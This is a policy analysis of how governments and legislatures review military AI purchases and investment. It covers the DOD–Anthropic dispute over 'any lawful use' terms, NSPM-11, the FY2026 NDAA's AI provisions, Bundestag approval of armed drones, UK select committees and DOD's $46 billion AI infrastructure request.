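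NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for pressing needs, but must report them to the White House. The White House did not define a pattern or give suppliers a chance to respond before they lose the work. One refusal to sign a contract would not seem to be a repeated pattern, but refusing the same clause at three agencies might be.

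The accountability pillar also limits the government. It prohibits censorship, ideological bias in AI and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This wording could still allow very large-scale surveillance that no law forbids, a possibility central to Anthropic's objection. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismisses the references to constitutional rights as "lip service".

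NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose accompanying guidance prohibited uses such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 calls for new guidance and a classified annex, so other limits may exist. But a president can revoke a predecessor's list of prohibited uses with one sentence, as President Trump did. NSPM-11 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

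### Terms for the rest of the government

In March 2026, shortly after the order against Anthropic, GSA proposed a similar licence for other federal buyers. Its draft AI clause would have let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose. By June, after a round of comments, GSA had removed the licence from the draft. Without such a term, an agency has to read each vendor's usage policy and negotiate exceptions. This takes more work, but it allows a tax office and a border agency to have different limits, as they probably should.

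OMB's memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, regulates the content of AI models' answers. It carries out a presidential order of July 2025 and requires agencies to write two principles into their contracts for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. Few people would object to accuracy, but the people who write and enforce a neutrality rule have to decide which judgements are partisan. By setting these terms, the government is making policy by contract, as Anthropic was.

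M-26-04 also tells agencies to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy and basic documentation of the model. This is probably its most useful requirement for policy reviewers, because an agency that has read the vendor's restrictions can challenge them, accept them or choose another vendor before its staff depend on the product.

### The case for the elected government

The administration's central argument is that military decisions belong to democratically accountable officials. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company for a bad decision about war. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and DOD, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Amodei has also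 accepted that DOD, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Another argument is operational. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael told the California court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed that DOD call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, that was a bad proposal, because a crew facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

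These arguments show that a supplier should not control an operation once it has begun, but they are weaker grounds for making a supplier agree to every lawful use beforehand. Hegseth told Anthropic that DOD had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic could not veto military policy, since DOD could carry out the same policy with another company's model. The case for requiring agreement is much stronger if only one model can do a vital job, because the supplier's terms then become the country's policy in practice. Governments therefore need to know how quickly they could switch models to judge how much power a supplier has.

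Saying that "the elected government" decided is also too simple. A department wrote the "any lawful use" rule, and its own lawyers will usually judge what is lawful. Elections are a slow check on a classified programme that voters do not know about.

### The case for letting a supplier refuse

A developer sees how its model behaves in training and testing, including failures that a customer may not see in a short trial. Amodei told DOD that Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer that thinks its brakes are unsafe above a certain speed should be free to refuse to sell them for racing cars, and the customer can buy other brakes. Anthropic offered several times to help DOD move to another supplier.

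This argument supports one of Anthropic's refusals better than the other. The developer's evidence should carry weight on whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, because that is largely a technical question. Whether the state should conduct mass surveillance of its own population is mainly a question about rights. Anthropic also raised a technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company calls mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and an accurate model would not remove that objection. Expertise in building AI gives a company no special authority on constitutional rights, though it is still free, like any company, to turn down work it considers wrong.

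A limit based on a model's reliability should also change with the evidence. The supplier could name the tests a model must pass before the limit is lifted, and DOD could run them. Without such tests, a customer can't tell a safety limit from a permanent moral objection.

A supplier's refusal may satisfy its conscience without protecting the public. DOD found other companies within hours, and a competitor with fewer scruples may also have a less reliable model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the dispute coincided with a rise in Claude's popularity and a backlash against OpenAI, so customers can reward a refusal. But public opinion is an unreliable substitute for law, and it will not help when a contract is secret.

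When a supplier sets its limits and how the government may penalize it for them matter more than whether it may refuse at all. A supplier should state its limits before the government signs, and should not add new ones while people depend on the system. The government should be able to choose another supplier, as Judge Lin also accepted. But it should label a company a security threat only if the company's conduct would justify the label without the contract dispute. Otherwise, suppliers have good reason to keep quiet about their products' faults.

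### The case for the legislature

Both earlier positions depend on the phrase "lawful use", which sets little limit where the law has a gap. Suppose an agency can legally obtain location, shopping and social media records on a million people. At an hour per profile, 500 analysts would need a full year to turn those records into a profile of each person. A model that did the same work for 10 cents a person would cost $100,000. Legislators may never have prohibited such a programme because nobody could have staffed it. An "any lawful use" clause would permit it without anyone having decided that it should exist.

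The statutes in the Anthropic cases have a similar problem. Congress passed Section 3252 out of concern about attacks on military systems through global supply chains, and DOD's instructions at the time described foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Nobody in 2010 was thinking about an American company that openly trained its product to refuse some orders. The appeals court had to decide how the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law applied to a machine Congress had not imagined.

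A law would bind every supplier and outlast the officials who negotiated a particular contract. It would also apply to models the government builds or downloads for itself, where there is no supplier to object. DOD's directive on autonomous weapons is less permanent than a law because a defence secretary can rewrite it.

A legislature may take years to agree on limits, and a rule that names today's technology could soon be out of date. Legislators also have no special knowledge of when a model fails. They could address the last two problems by restricting the act itself, such as profiling Americans in bulk without a warrant, and leaving officials to set and update the tests. Deadlock is harder to solve, and if Congress does nothing, departments and suppliers will keep making policy through their contracts.

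The legislature should set the limits on surveillance and the use of force. The department should choose its operations within those limits, and the supplier should disclose what its product can't safely do and remain free to decline the sale. This division would not have prevented every dispute between DOD and Anthropic, because they also disagreed about trust. But the surveillance clause would have mattered much less if a statute had already set the limits on surveillance.

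The Congressional Research Service gives Congress several options without recommending one. Congress could examine how far DOD's power to declare a company a supply-chain risk extends, and how its use affects innovation. It could pass legislation on AI in sensitive applications such as public surveillance, as part of a wider approach to regulating AI. Or it could wait to see whether the two sides reach an agreement or the courts act again. The service also suggests questions for members, including how much it costs an agency to switch models and how penalizing a company for its safety measures would affect other companies' safety work.

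Measuring the cost of switching suppliers is the best place to start, because it would show whether a supplier can dictate terms. Waiting for the courts is the weakest option. Even if the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, it will most likely base its decision on a procurement law or the company's constitutional rights. DOD could still write "any lawful use" into its next contract, and Congress would still not have decided which uses should be lawful.

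## What can legislatures check, and when?

A legislature can decide which uses of AI should be lawful, but it often learns of purchases too late to affect them. Congress grants DOD money in large sums for broad purposes, and officials choose most of the individual contracts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion. The $200 million ceiling on each of DOD's July 2025 AI awards is about 0.02% of that. Members voting on such a total are unlikely to notice one AI contract unless a law or a committee singles it out.

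Legislatures have five main tools for doing this. The table lists them from the earliest to the latest.

| Tool | Usual timing | What it can stop | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before purchase | After negotiation, before signature | The contract, or part of it | Price, quantity and terms, as the ministry presents them |
| Conditions written into law | When the legislature grants money or powers | Particular products or uses, or spending until the department meets a condition | Little, unless the law also requires a report |
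| Required notices and reports | Often after the decision | Nothing directly | Facts that the law names in advance |
| Hearings and subpoenas | At any time, but often after a dispute | Nothing directly, though officials may change course under pressure | Reasons, documents and disagreements |
| Requested audits | Months or years later | Nothing directly | What the department bought and whether it followed the rules |

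### Approval before purchase

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has the strongest of these tools. Its budget committee must approve every defence purchase above €25 million. The defence ministry submitted 103 such purchases in 2025, worth more than €83.5 billion, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026). CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026) reports that the threshold still applied on 4 November 2026, when the committee approved six of the seven new purchases on its agenda. The seventh, for anti-tank missiles, came off the agenda without explanation.

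A February 2026 vote on armed drones is the closest German parallel to buying a new AI system, because the drones were still in development. The defence ministry wanted permission to spend up to €4.3 billion over several years, according to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*. The committee approved a first order of about €540 million from two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, and capped purchases at €1 billion from each.

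The Bundestag's budget committee normally approves the full value of a contract. In February it approved only part of the sum for the Bundeswehr's kamikaze drones and adopted a binding resolution that also required the defence ministry to report back. Under the draft resolution, the ministry would need approval for each further order, even below the cap (ZDFheute, *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*). The committee had good reason not to approve the full sum, because the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, had said in November that the drones were still a few weeks from passing their technical tests.

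The vote also let members ask about ownership, not just cost. The American investor Peter Thiel owns part of Stark Defence, and the Green politician Sebastian Schäfer complained that the government had no information of its own about the company's owners, according to Swissinfo's *Deutscher Parlamentsausschuss billigt Kamikazedrohnen für Militär*. Pistorius replied that Thiel held a single-digit percentage and had no access to operations. Members got this answer before the ministry signed, but Pistorius was relying on a written assurance from the contractor.

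The committee does use its power. In April it paused an order for tank containers after the unit price rose by 105%. In July it approved four frigates but required its separate consent for four more, as *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Rüstungsprojekte für 9,5 Milliarden* reports. The committee gave that consent in October.

But the committee approved the July frigates and 15 other projects in a single sitting, which left little time to discuss each one. Together, the 16 projects were worth over €9.5 billion. In September the opposition party Die Linke predicted that members would wave through more than 70 further purchases by the end of the year (Die Linke im Bundestag, *Keine Militärausgaben in Milliardenhöhe im Blanko-Check-Verfahren*). A high approval rate doesn't prove that scrutiny is weak, since a ministry may change or withdraw a proposal it expects to lose.

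The rule may change. The head of the military procurement office reopened the debate about the threshold in August 2025, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, who chairs the Bundestag's defence committee, proposed abolishing the submissions, involving parliament earlier and having a new parliamentary body oversee the planning. By November the parties' ideas about better parliamentary control had moved surprisingly close together, according to a survey in Reservistenverband's *Bessere Rüstungskontrolle*.

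Röwekamp's plan would help with policy review because, by the time a contract reaches the budget committee, the ministry has usually chosen the product and negotiated the price, so members can do little to change the aim. They also see only one contract at a time. Schäfer complained in September that the ministry itself lacked an overview of its projects, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD, Grüne und Linke bemängeln geplanten Wehretat für 2027* (2026). But if the Bundestag gave up its vote on contracts, it would lose its best means of enforcing what it had agreed during planning. It would be safer to add the early discussion and keep the later vote for the most important purchases.

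The German rule also selects purchases by price. A similar American threshold would probably have covered DOD's four AI awards but not the $1 ChatGPT offer. Because the German rule covers only defence, it would not apply to a model that a police force or tax office used to choose whom to investigate.

### Conditions written into law

Congress can't give one of its committees the same power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. For example, the president must notify Congress of large arms sales. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

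Congress has more power when a department needs something from it. It can attach conditions to funding before granting it, and a president who dislikes the conditions has to veto the whole bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several conditions. Section 1509 limits funds for a DOD project to connect the armed services' command systems until the defence secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Section 1507 protects certain teams that test DOD's cyber defences, and so might find out that a system is unsafe, by preventing the secretary from abolishing them without first giving Congress a specified certification.

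A condition can also affect officials personally. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). This puts pressure on the people responsible without stopping a programme that troops may need.

When Congress withholds money until a department submits a document, the department could submit a poor one. Congress could reduce that risk by asking for evidence instead of a plan. For example, it could withhold most of an AI programme's money until the defence committees receive test results for the version DOD intends to use. This condition should be compatible with *Chadha* because DOD would have to deliver the results but would not need the committees' approval. If the results were bad, members could cut the programme in the next budget.

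Bans are simpler. The defence act for fiscal year 2019 effectively stopped the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the act for fiscal year 2026 effectively stops DOD from using DeepSeek's models. A ban works when legislators can name the product, but it works poorly for dual-use abilities.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Most of the AI provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 require DOD to set up teams, write policies and report to Congress, which is weaker than a ban. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the act became law on 18 December 2025 and contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up the use of AI. The table shows the deadlines that matter most for review.

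| Section | What DOD must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |
| 1534 | Set up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated places to try out AI | 1 April 2026 |
| | Brief the defence committees on its goals | 1 August 2026 |
| 1535 | Set up a steering committee on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 |
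| | Send Congress the committee's report | 31 January 2027 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on security rules for AI suppliers | 16 June 2026 |
| 1061 | Notify Congress of a waiver for an autonomous weapon | Within 30 days of each waiver |

Section 1533 comes closest to creating a review of AI purchases. It sets up a team of technology and purchasing officials from across DOD, led by the department's chief AI officer. The team must develop a framework with standards for performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. It must also write guidelines for evaluating models that DOD is considering buying, and create a process for approving particular uses.

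The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), also calls for procedures that let DOD rely on other agencies' assessments, which could avoid much repeated testing.

The approval process could become a policy review if the officials who run it are willing to reject uses that work well but that DOD should not pursue. Congress left that choice to DOD. Congress also set no minimum performance standard, so DOD could meet every deadline and still approve a weak model.

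The compulsory assessments also leave out many systems. To count as "major", a system must meet all of these conditions:

- it is part of an important information system, or materially affects one, where a security failure would do serious harm;
- at least 500 people in DOD use it each year;
- it supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other work, such as personnel and administration.

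Systems that DOD has not deployed and uses only for research, development or testing don't count either. By January 2028, DOD would have to assess an office assistant with 5,000 users if it met the other conditions, but not an AI agent that 40 specialists use to look for ways into foreign networks. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the exclusions may cover some of DOD's most powerful and consequential AI. They suggest that Congress ask how DOD plans to assess those systems and consider standards for them in a later law.

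The number of users is a poor guide to the harm a faulty system could do to people outside DOD, though it is a reasonable guide to how many people inside DOD would be affected. Congress could fix this by adding a condition that makes any system major if it helps select targets or could break into other people's computers, however few people use it.

Basumallik and colleagues also criticise the vague wording and the long timetable. The law doesn't define terms such as "governance structures", so Congress will find it hard to judge whether DOD has created good ones. DOD has about two years from the act's passage to finish the assessments, while developers release new models many times a year. In June 2026 NSPM-11 gave the department 120 days, until 3 October, to revise its purchasing procedures so that it could adopt the newest models quickly. DOD therefore had to change how it buys models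 almost eight months before it must finish the framework for judging them.

Section 1535 deals with AI that does not exist yet. The steering committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the second-highest military officer, must forecast how advanced AI could develop and how adversaries might use it. It must also propose a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems, including artificial general intelligence, and ways to keep people in charge of decisions. This section is the part of the act most likely to raise the question of whether DOD should have a capability at all.

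But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it could hold just three or four meetings before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will leave the work to subordinates, who may write an acceptable report and avoid the difficult disagreements. The committee continues for 11 months after the report is due, until the end of 2027, with no further deliverables. Congress could ask it to explain during that time which of its proposals DOD has put into practice.

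Section 1061 is much more precise. When DOD waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, it must give the defence committees an unclassified written notice that describes the weapon, the reason and how long the waiver should last. It can put sensitive details in a classified annex. Earlier laws required a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons DOD approves and deploys.

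A notice can't stop DOD from using the weapon, because DOD could lawfully grant a waiver, use the weapon for four weeks and then tell Congress. Section 1061 also doesn't require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than planned. Basumallik and colleagues point out that older waivers might not appear in the annual reports, and they propose compulsory updates. Congress could also require notice before DOD uses the weapon, with an exception for an attack already under way.

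Section 1513 could have the most direct effect on suppliers, because it requires DOD to write security standards for AI and apply them to contractors. The standards must cover dangers such as malicious insiders and attackers who tamper with training data. DOD must also weigh the risk of a security failure against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth seems to favour speed. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, he tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Congress will have to examine how DOD weighs these risks, because the law doesn't specify how much security is enough.

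The public can't easily tell whether DOD met the 2026 deadlines. As of 30 June, three months after the deadline for setting up the steering committee, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that DOD had set up the committee or that the committee had met. The act doesn't require DOD to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

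DOD has to inform the defence committees, but not the public, about the assessment team, the sandboxes and the security rules. Committee members may therefore know whether the department is on time when the public does not. Requiring a short public statement after each deadline would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets.

### The unfinished 2027 act

In early December 2026, Congress had still not passed the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. A vote to begin debate in the Senate failed 50–46 on 14 July. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July. According to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran.

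Staff began combining the two chambers' bills in September. Committee leaders planned to meet in late November to negotiate the remaining differences, with floor votes in December at the earliest, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The House bill would create a programme to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DOD, from development to daily use (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). GAO's study of AI purchases found that agencies kept no systematic record of what went wrong, a problem the programme would partly address. The House committee's bill also included a framework for deploying new models rapidly. The Senate committee's bill calls for a department-wide system for AI agents (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*).

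Both bills would make DOD set new policy on autonomous weapons. The House bill would give DOD a year and require it to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate bill would write much more of the policy into law, including the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Directive 3000.09 already uses. The Senate bill doesn't mention the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether DOD could still grant them.

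The Senate's approach is better for limits that should outlast one defence secretary, but detailed rules may become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the rules expire one or two years after they take effect, so that Congress has to review them. That might work for technical requirements. An expiry date on the principle of human judgement would be dangerous, because a deadlocked Congress could let it lapse without anyone voting to remove it.

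Disputes unrelated to AI caused almost all of the delay. The chambers are divided over Iran and the size of the budget, and the House voted to attach its bill to another on voter identification. Congress puts AI rules in the defence act because it passes one nearly every year, but those rules can't become law until Congress settles every other dispute over the bill. If the act doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again with a new bill.

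### Hearings, subpoenas and the new Congress

A committee can hold a hearing without a new law. It can ask officials why they bought a model, which alternatives they rejected and who decided its permitted uses. If a witness refuses to appear or hand over documents, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to comply. The majority party chairs the committees and generally controls both hearings and subpoenas.

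Subpoenas are slow when an administration resists them. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer. After a long court fight, he gave evidence in June 2021, when a new president was in office. A supplier may be an easier source, since it can't claim the president's right to keep advice confidential. A committee could ask AI companies for the terms of their agreements with DOD, though classified parts would need separate handling.

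Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. According to Legal 500, they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including contracts and investments from the first two years of the Trump administration. That period includes the July 2025 awards, the break with Anthropic and the agreements for DOD's classified networks. The steering committee's report should arrive within weeks of the change in control, and the assessment framework should follow in summer 2027. The new committee chairs will therefore be the first to judge both.

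The new majority will find it much easier to investigate than to change the law. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress overrode his veto of the defence act for fiscal year 2021, but only because many Republicans joined in. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has said he is unsure whether Trump would sign even a compromise defence act this time.

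Spending bills give Democrats their best chance to impose conditions. Current federal funding expires after 11 December, and negotiators have discussed extending it into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). If they extend it, the new majority could write the spending bills for the rest of the year.

But Legal 500 also says Congress could fund DOD through a stopgap for the whole year. Stopgaps mostly continue the previous year's spending and generally prevent departments from starting new programmes. Blocking a budget is a poor substitute for reviewing it, because a stopgap would delay good and bad projects alike while DOD could keep paying for many of the AI products it already uses.

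### Audits on request

A committee that asks GAO for an audit gets evidence it could rarely collect itself, but the audit takes time. GAO's study of AI purchases took 18 months and came too late to help Congress decide anything about the July 2025 awards.

Committees could plan their requests around decisions they know are coming. Congress could ask GAO now to examine the Section 1533 framework as soon as DOD finishes it in June 2027. GAO could report early problems while DOD is still assessing its major systems. Members could also ask GAO to include systems with fewer than 500 users, because the law's definition limits what DOD must assess but not what GAO may study.

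The request can also cover policy, such as whether DOD should own the systems. A committee will learn very little about that if it asks only whether DOD met its deadlines.

### Britain reviews later

British MPs rely mostly on the later tools. The House of Commons approves each department's spending in large totals, known as Estimates. Unlike the Bundestag's committee, it does not vote on individual defence contracts. Select committees, small cross-party groups of MPs, then examine what departments have done. They can call witnesses and ask for documents, but cannot formally compel a minister to attend. The government normally replies to their reports within two months and can reject the recommendations.

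The Public Accounts Committee, like the National Audit Office, does not usually question the merits of a policy, but the Defence Committee can. If the Ministry of Defence bought a targeting model, the Defence Committee could ask whether the army should use it.

A select committee can ask these questions before the ministry signs a contract, but only if it knows the purchase is coming. MPs examined the OneWeb deal only after it was announced. A department could give the relevant committee a few weeks' notice of a high-risk AI purchase. The committee would have no veto, but ministers would have to answer its objections while they could still change the contract.

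German legislators also struggle to get information when the government doesn't need their vote. Jan Ralf Nolte of the AfD, an opposition party, complained in September that the government increasingly cites security as a reason not to answer written questions about the military, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben* (2026). A ministry has a much stronger reason to answer when it needs the budget committee's approval.

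### Is prior approval worth the delay?

The German evidence doesn't show that parliamentary approval causes most delays. Over a weekend in July 2026, the budget committee took the frigate order off its agenda because of doubts about the design, then approved it with conditions at that week's sitting. A much larger order for armoured vehicles slipped into 2027 while the ministry and the supplier, Rheinmetall, were still negotiating, before any request had reached the committee. These two cases can't show how much time officials spend preparing for the committee, which may be the larger burden.

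Long parliamentary recesses are a bigger problem for buying AI than for buying frigates. On 8 July, the committee approved its last large batch of purchases before the summer break. It approved the next on 23 September, 11 weeks later. A developer could replace a model in that time. A legislature that wants to approve AI purchases should let a small group of members act during a recess and set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for a vote. If the deadline passes without one, the department could run a limited trial but not deploy the model widely.

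Lobbying is harder to deal with. When one committee can stop a contract, a supplier knows whom to persuade, and members may favour a company that employs people in their district. In the drone case, critics already suspected defence companies of using promises about their products to profit from the growing budget, taz reports. Leaving the decision to officials doesn't remove the problem, because suppliers lobby them too, usually with less publicity. Committees can limit lobbying's influence by disclosing their members' meetings with suppliers and hearing from at least one tester whom the supplier doesn't pay.

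The strongest objection is that legislators have little technical knowledge. Any member of the budget committee could see that tank containers had doubled in price, but a price list doesn't show that an AI office assistant can also break into computers, or that its supplier has loosened its safeguards for a military customer. Without good evidence, members could reject useful products because of a frightening news story and approve dangerous ones to save money.

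Prior approval is therefore worth having for the few purchases that could do the most harm. Legislators could approve a small first order, set a limit and require the department to return before it buys more, as in the drone vote. For AI, the department should also have to return before giving the model to new users or putting it to a more dangerous use, and should bring test results from the trial. Congress could get close to this by releasing a programme's money in stages, as long as each stage depends on evidence and not on a committee's consent.

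### Where legislatures can find expertise

In the US, neither GAO's technology team nor the Congressional Research Service can follow every purchase for every committee. Reopening the Office of Technology Assessment would add a congressional body that could spend a year on a difficult question, such as whether DOD should own AI agents that attack networks.

The Office cost about $22 million in its final year, or roughly $50 million at today's prices. That is less than 1% of the $7.2 billion that the US government has committed to AI contracts for 2026. A revived Office would still need new rules to avoid the old complaint that its studies arrived too late. It could publish short papers within weeks as well as full studies.

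Other parliaments have kept similar bodies. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings for MPs and peers. The Bundestag has had an office for technology assessment since 1990. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it, and it published a long study of autonomous weapons in 2020. These offices are good at explaining a technology and its likely effects, but they don't normally test a particular model before a ministry buys it.

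A committee needs someone who can read a test report and notice what is missing, such as how hard the testers tried or whether they used the version being offered. One or two permanent advisers with security clearances could do this for a defence committee. Fellowships can bring engineers into legislators' offices more quickly, but fellows often leave after a year or two. Outside funders pay for some fellowships, so committees should disclose who those funders are and keep the fellows away from decisions that affect them.

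Legislatures also don't need their own laboratories. A law could require the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to brief the relevant committee before a high-risk purchase. The advisers could then question the testers without going through the buying department. This would help most with dual-use products, where the department may have asked only whether the model does the job it needs.

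## How should public investment in AI computing and research be reviewed?

A government that funds AI development pays for a plan, so reviewers have to judge forecasts of what the machines will cost, when they will work and who will need them. Testers can't examine a data centre before it is built, as they can a model before a ministry buys it. The benefits may arrive years later, after the officials who promised them have left their posts.

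Funding can also create an ability that nobody asked for. A department that licenses a chatbot gets one product on the supplier's terms, while a department that owns a large computing site can train or run many models and lend the machines to other agencies. If it uses its own models, no supplier's usage policy restricts it. A site that ministers approved for planning aircraft repairs could later be used to sort through intercepted phone calls. The state should therefore hold a policy review when it decides to pay for the computers, even if nobody has chosen a model yet.

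### What the AI Arsenal would build

In April 2026 DOD asked Congress for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal year 2027, more than six times what the whole US government has committed to AI contracts for 2026. Other reports give $29.5 billion, which covers only the largest part, the "AI Arsenal". The rest would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of DOD's computing and communications. This breakdown comes from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which DOD published as the Department of War.

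| Part of the request | Amount | Who would spend it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, equipment | $29.5 billion | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Other equipment | $4.2 billion | DISA |
| Operations and maintenance | $12.3 billion | DISA |
| Total | $46.0 billion | |

DOD would use the AI Arsenal money to build data centres at several sites at once, secure them for highly classified intelligence and install a first fleet of AI supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The wider request includes regional computing centres in the US and abroad, a core for training models, and computers in containers that troops could use in the field. Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

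DOD says it now buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI, in scattered clusters, which it calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". Pooling the chips should help, because one command could use those that another leaves idle. Owning them would also partly meet NSPM-11's requirement that no company be able to switch off AI that a mission depends on. But DOD would still rely on a few companies for the chips, and probably on commercial developers for the best models.

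The public justification is thin for a request of this size. The Department of War overview covers the $46 billion in one paragraph, which doesn't give the number of chips or sites or a completion date. The same document does give a quantity for a much smaller item, five fireboats for $273 million. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* points out that DISA's $4.2 billion equipment line received no money in 2025 or 2026, so Congress has no earlier results to judge it by.

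It is also unclear who would use the machines. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the machines would support AI across the federal government as well as DOD. That could spread the cost over more users, but it could also give an immigration or police agency far more computing power than Congress discussed giving it.

### Why DOD wanted reconciliation

DOD put the entire $46 billion in a $350 billion package that it wanted Congress to pass through budget reconciliation. In this procedure, Congress first adopts a budget resolution that sets how much certain committees may change spending, taxes or the debt limit. Those committees write the details. The Senate can then pass the bill by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The resulting money is "mandatory", which means that the reconciliation law provides it directly, rather than the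 annual appropriations acts.

The armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, so the appropriations committees lose their chance to examine the request line by line. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law provided about $152 billion for defence without the usual report linking each provision to a line in the budget.

Jules Hurst, then DOD's acting chief financial officer, said in April that the department had requested mandatory money to cover one-time increases and to get "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds". To obligate money is to commit it legally, for example by signing a contract. Flexibility is a reasonable argument for the $12.3 billion in DISA's operating account, because Congress normally provides operating money for one year at a time, which suits salaries and fuel better than a building project. But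 DOD doesn't need reconciliation to get that flexibility, since Congress can also make an ordinary appropriation last for several years.

The description "one-time" is harder to accept. The budget documents call the supercomputers an "initial fleet", which suggests that DOD expects to buy more. Computers also need electricity, staff and eventually replacement. If DOD spent $20 billion of the AI Arsenal money on chips that lasted five years, it would have to spend an average of $4 billion a year to replace them at the same price.

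The AI Arsenal would need software, too. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that DOD pays for most AI software in its command centres from operating accounts that the Iran war has depleted, and that the White House's emergency request in June included no dedicated money for it. The article acknowledges that Lackey's company sells such software and would benefit from the extra money. Still, a review of the AI Arsenal should cover the whole cost of using it, because DOD would gain little from supercomputers if their users couldn't afford the software to run on them.

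### Why appropriators objected

In June the House Appropriations Committee called the use of reconciliation for major defence purchases "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reports. It wanted to fund recurring purchases through the annual appropriations process. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators doubted Congress would pass another defence reconciliation bill. A project that depends entirely on that bill would receive no money if it failed to pass.

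The Senate Appropriations Committee added two practical objections in November. The first was that stopgap funding laws extend ordinary appropriations but not money from reconciliation. The second was that DOD had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it, a slower rate than for ordinary appropriations. The committee is not neutral, because appropriators lose influence when another committee writes the spending law. But the slow spending is still evidence that a large sum doesn't guarantee quick results.

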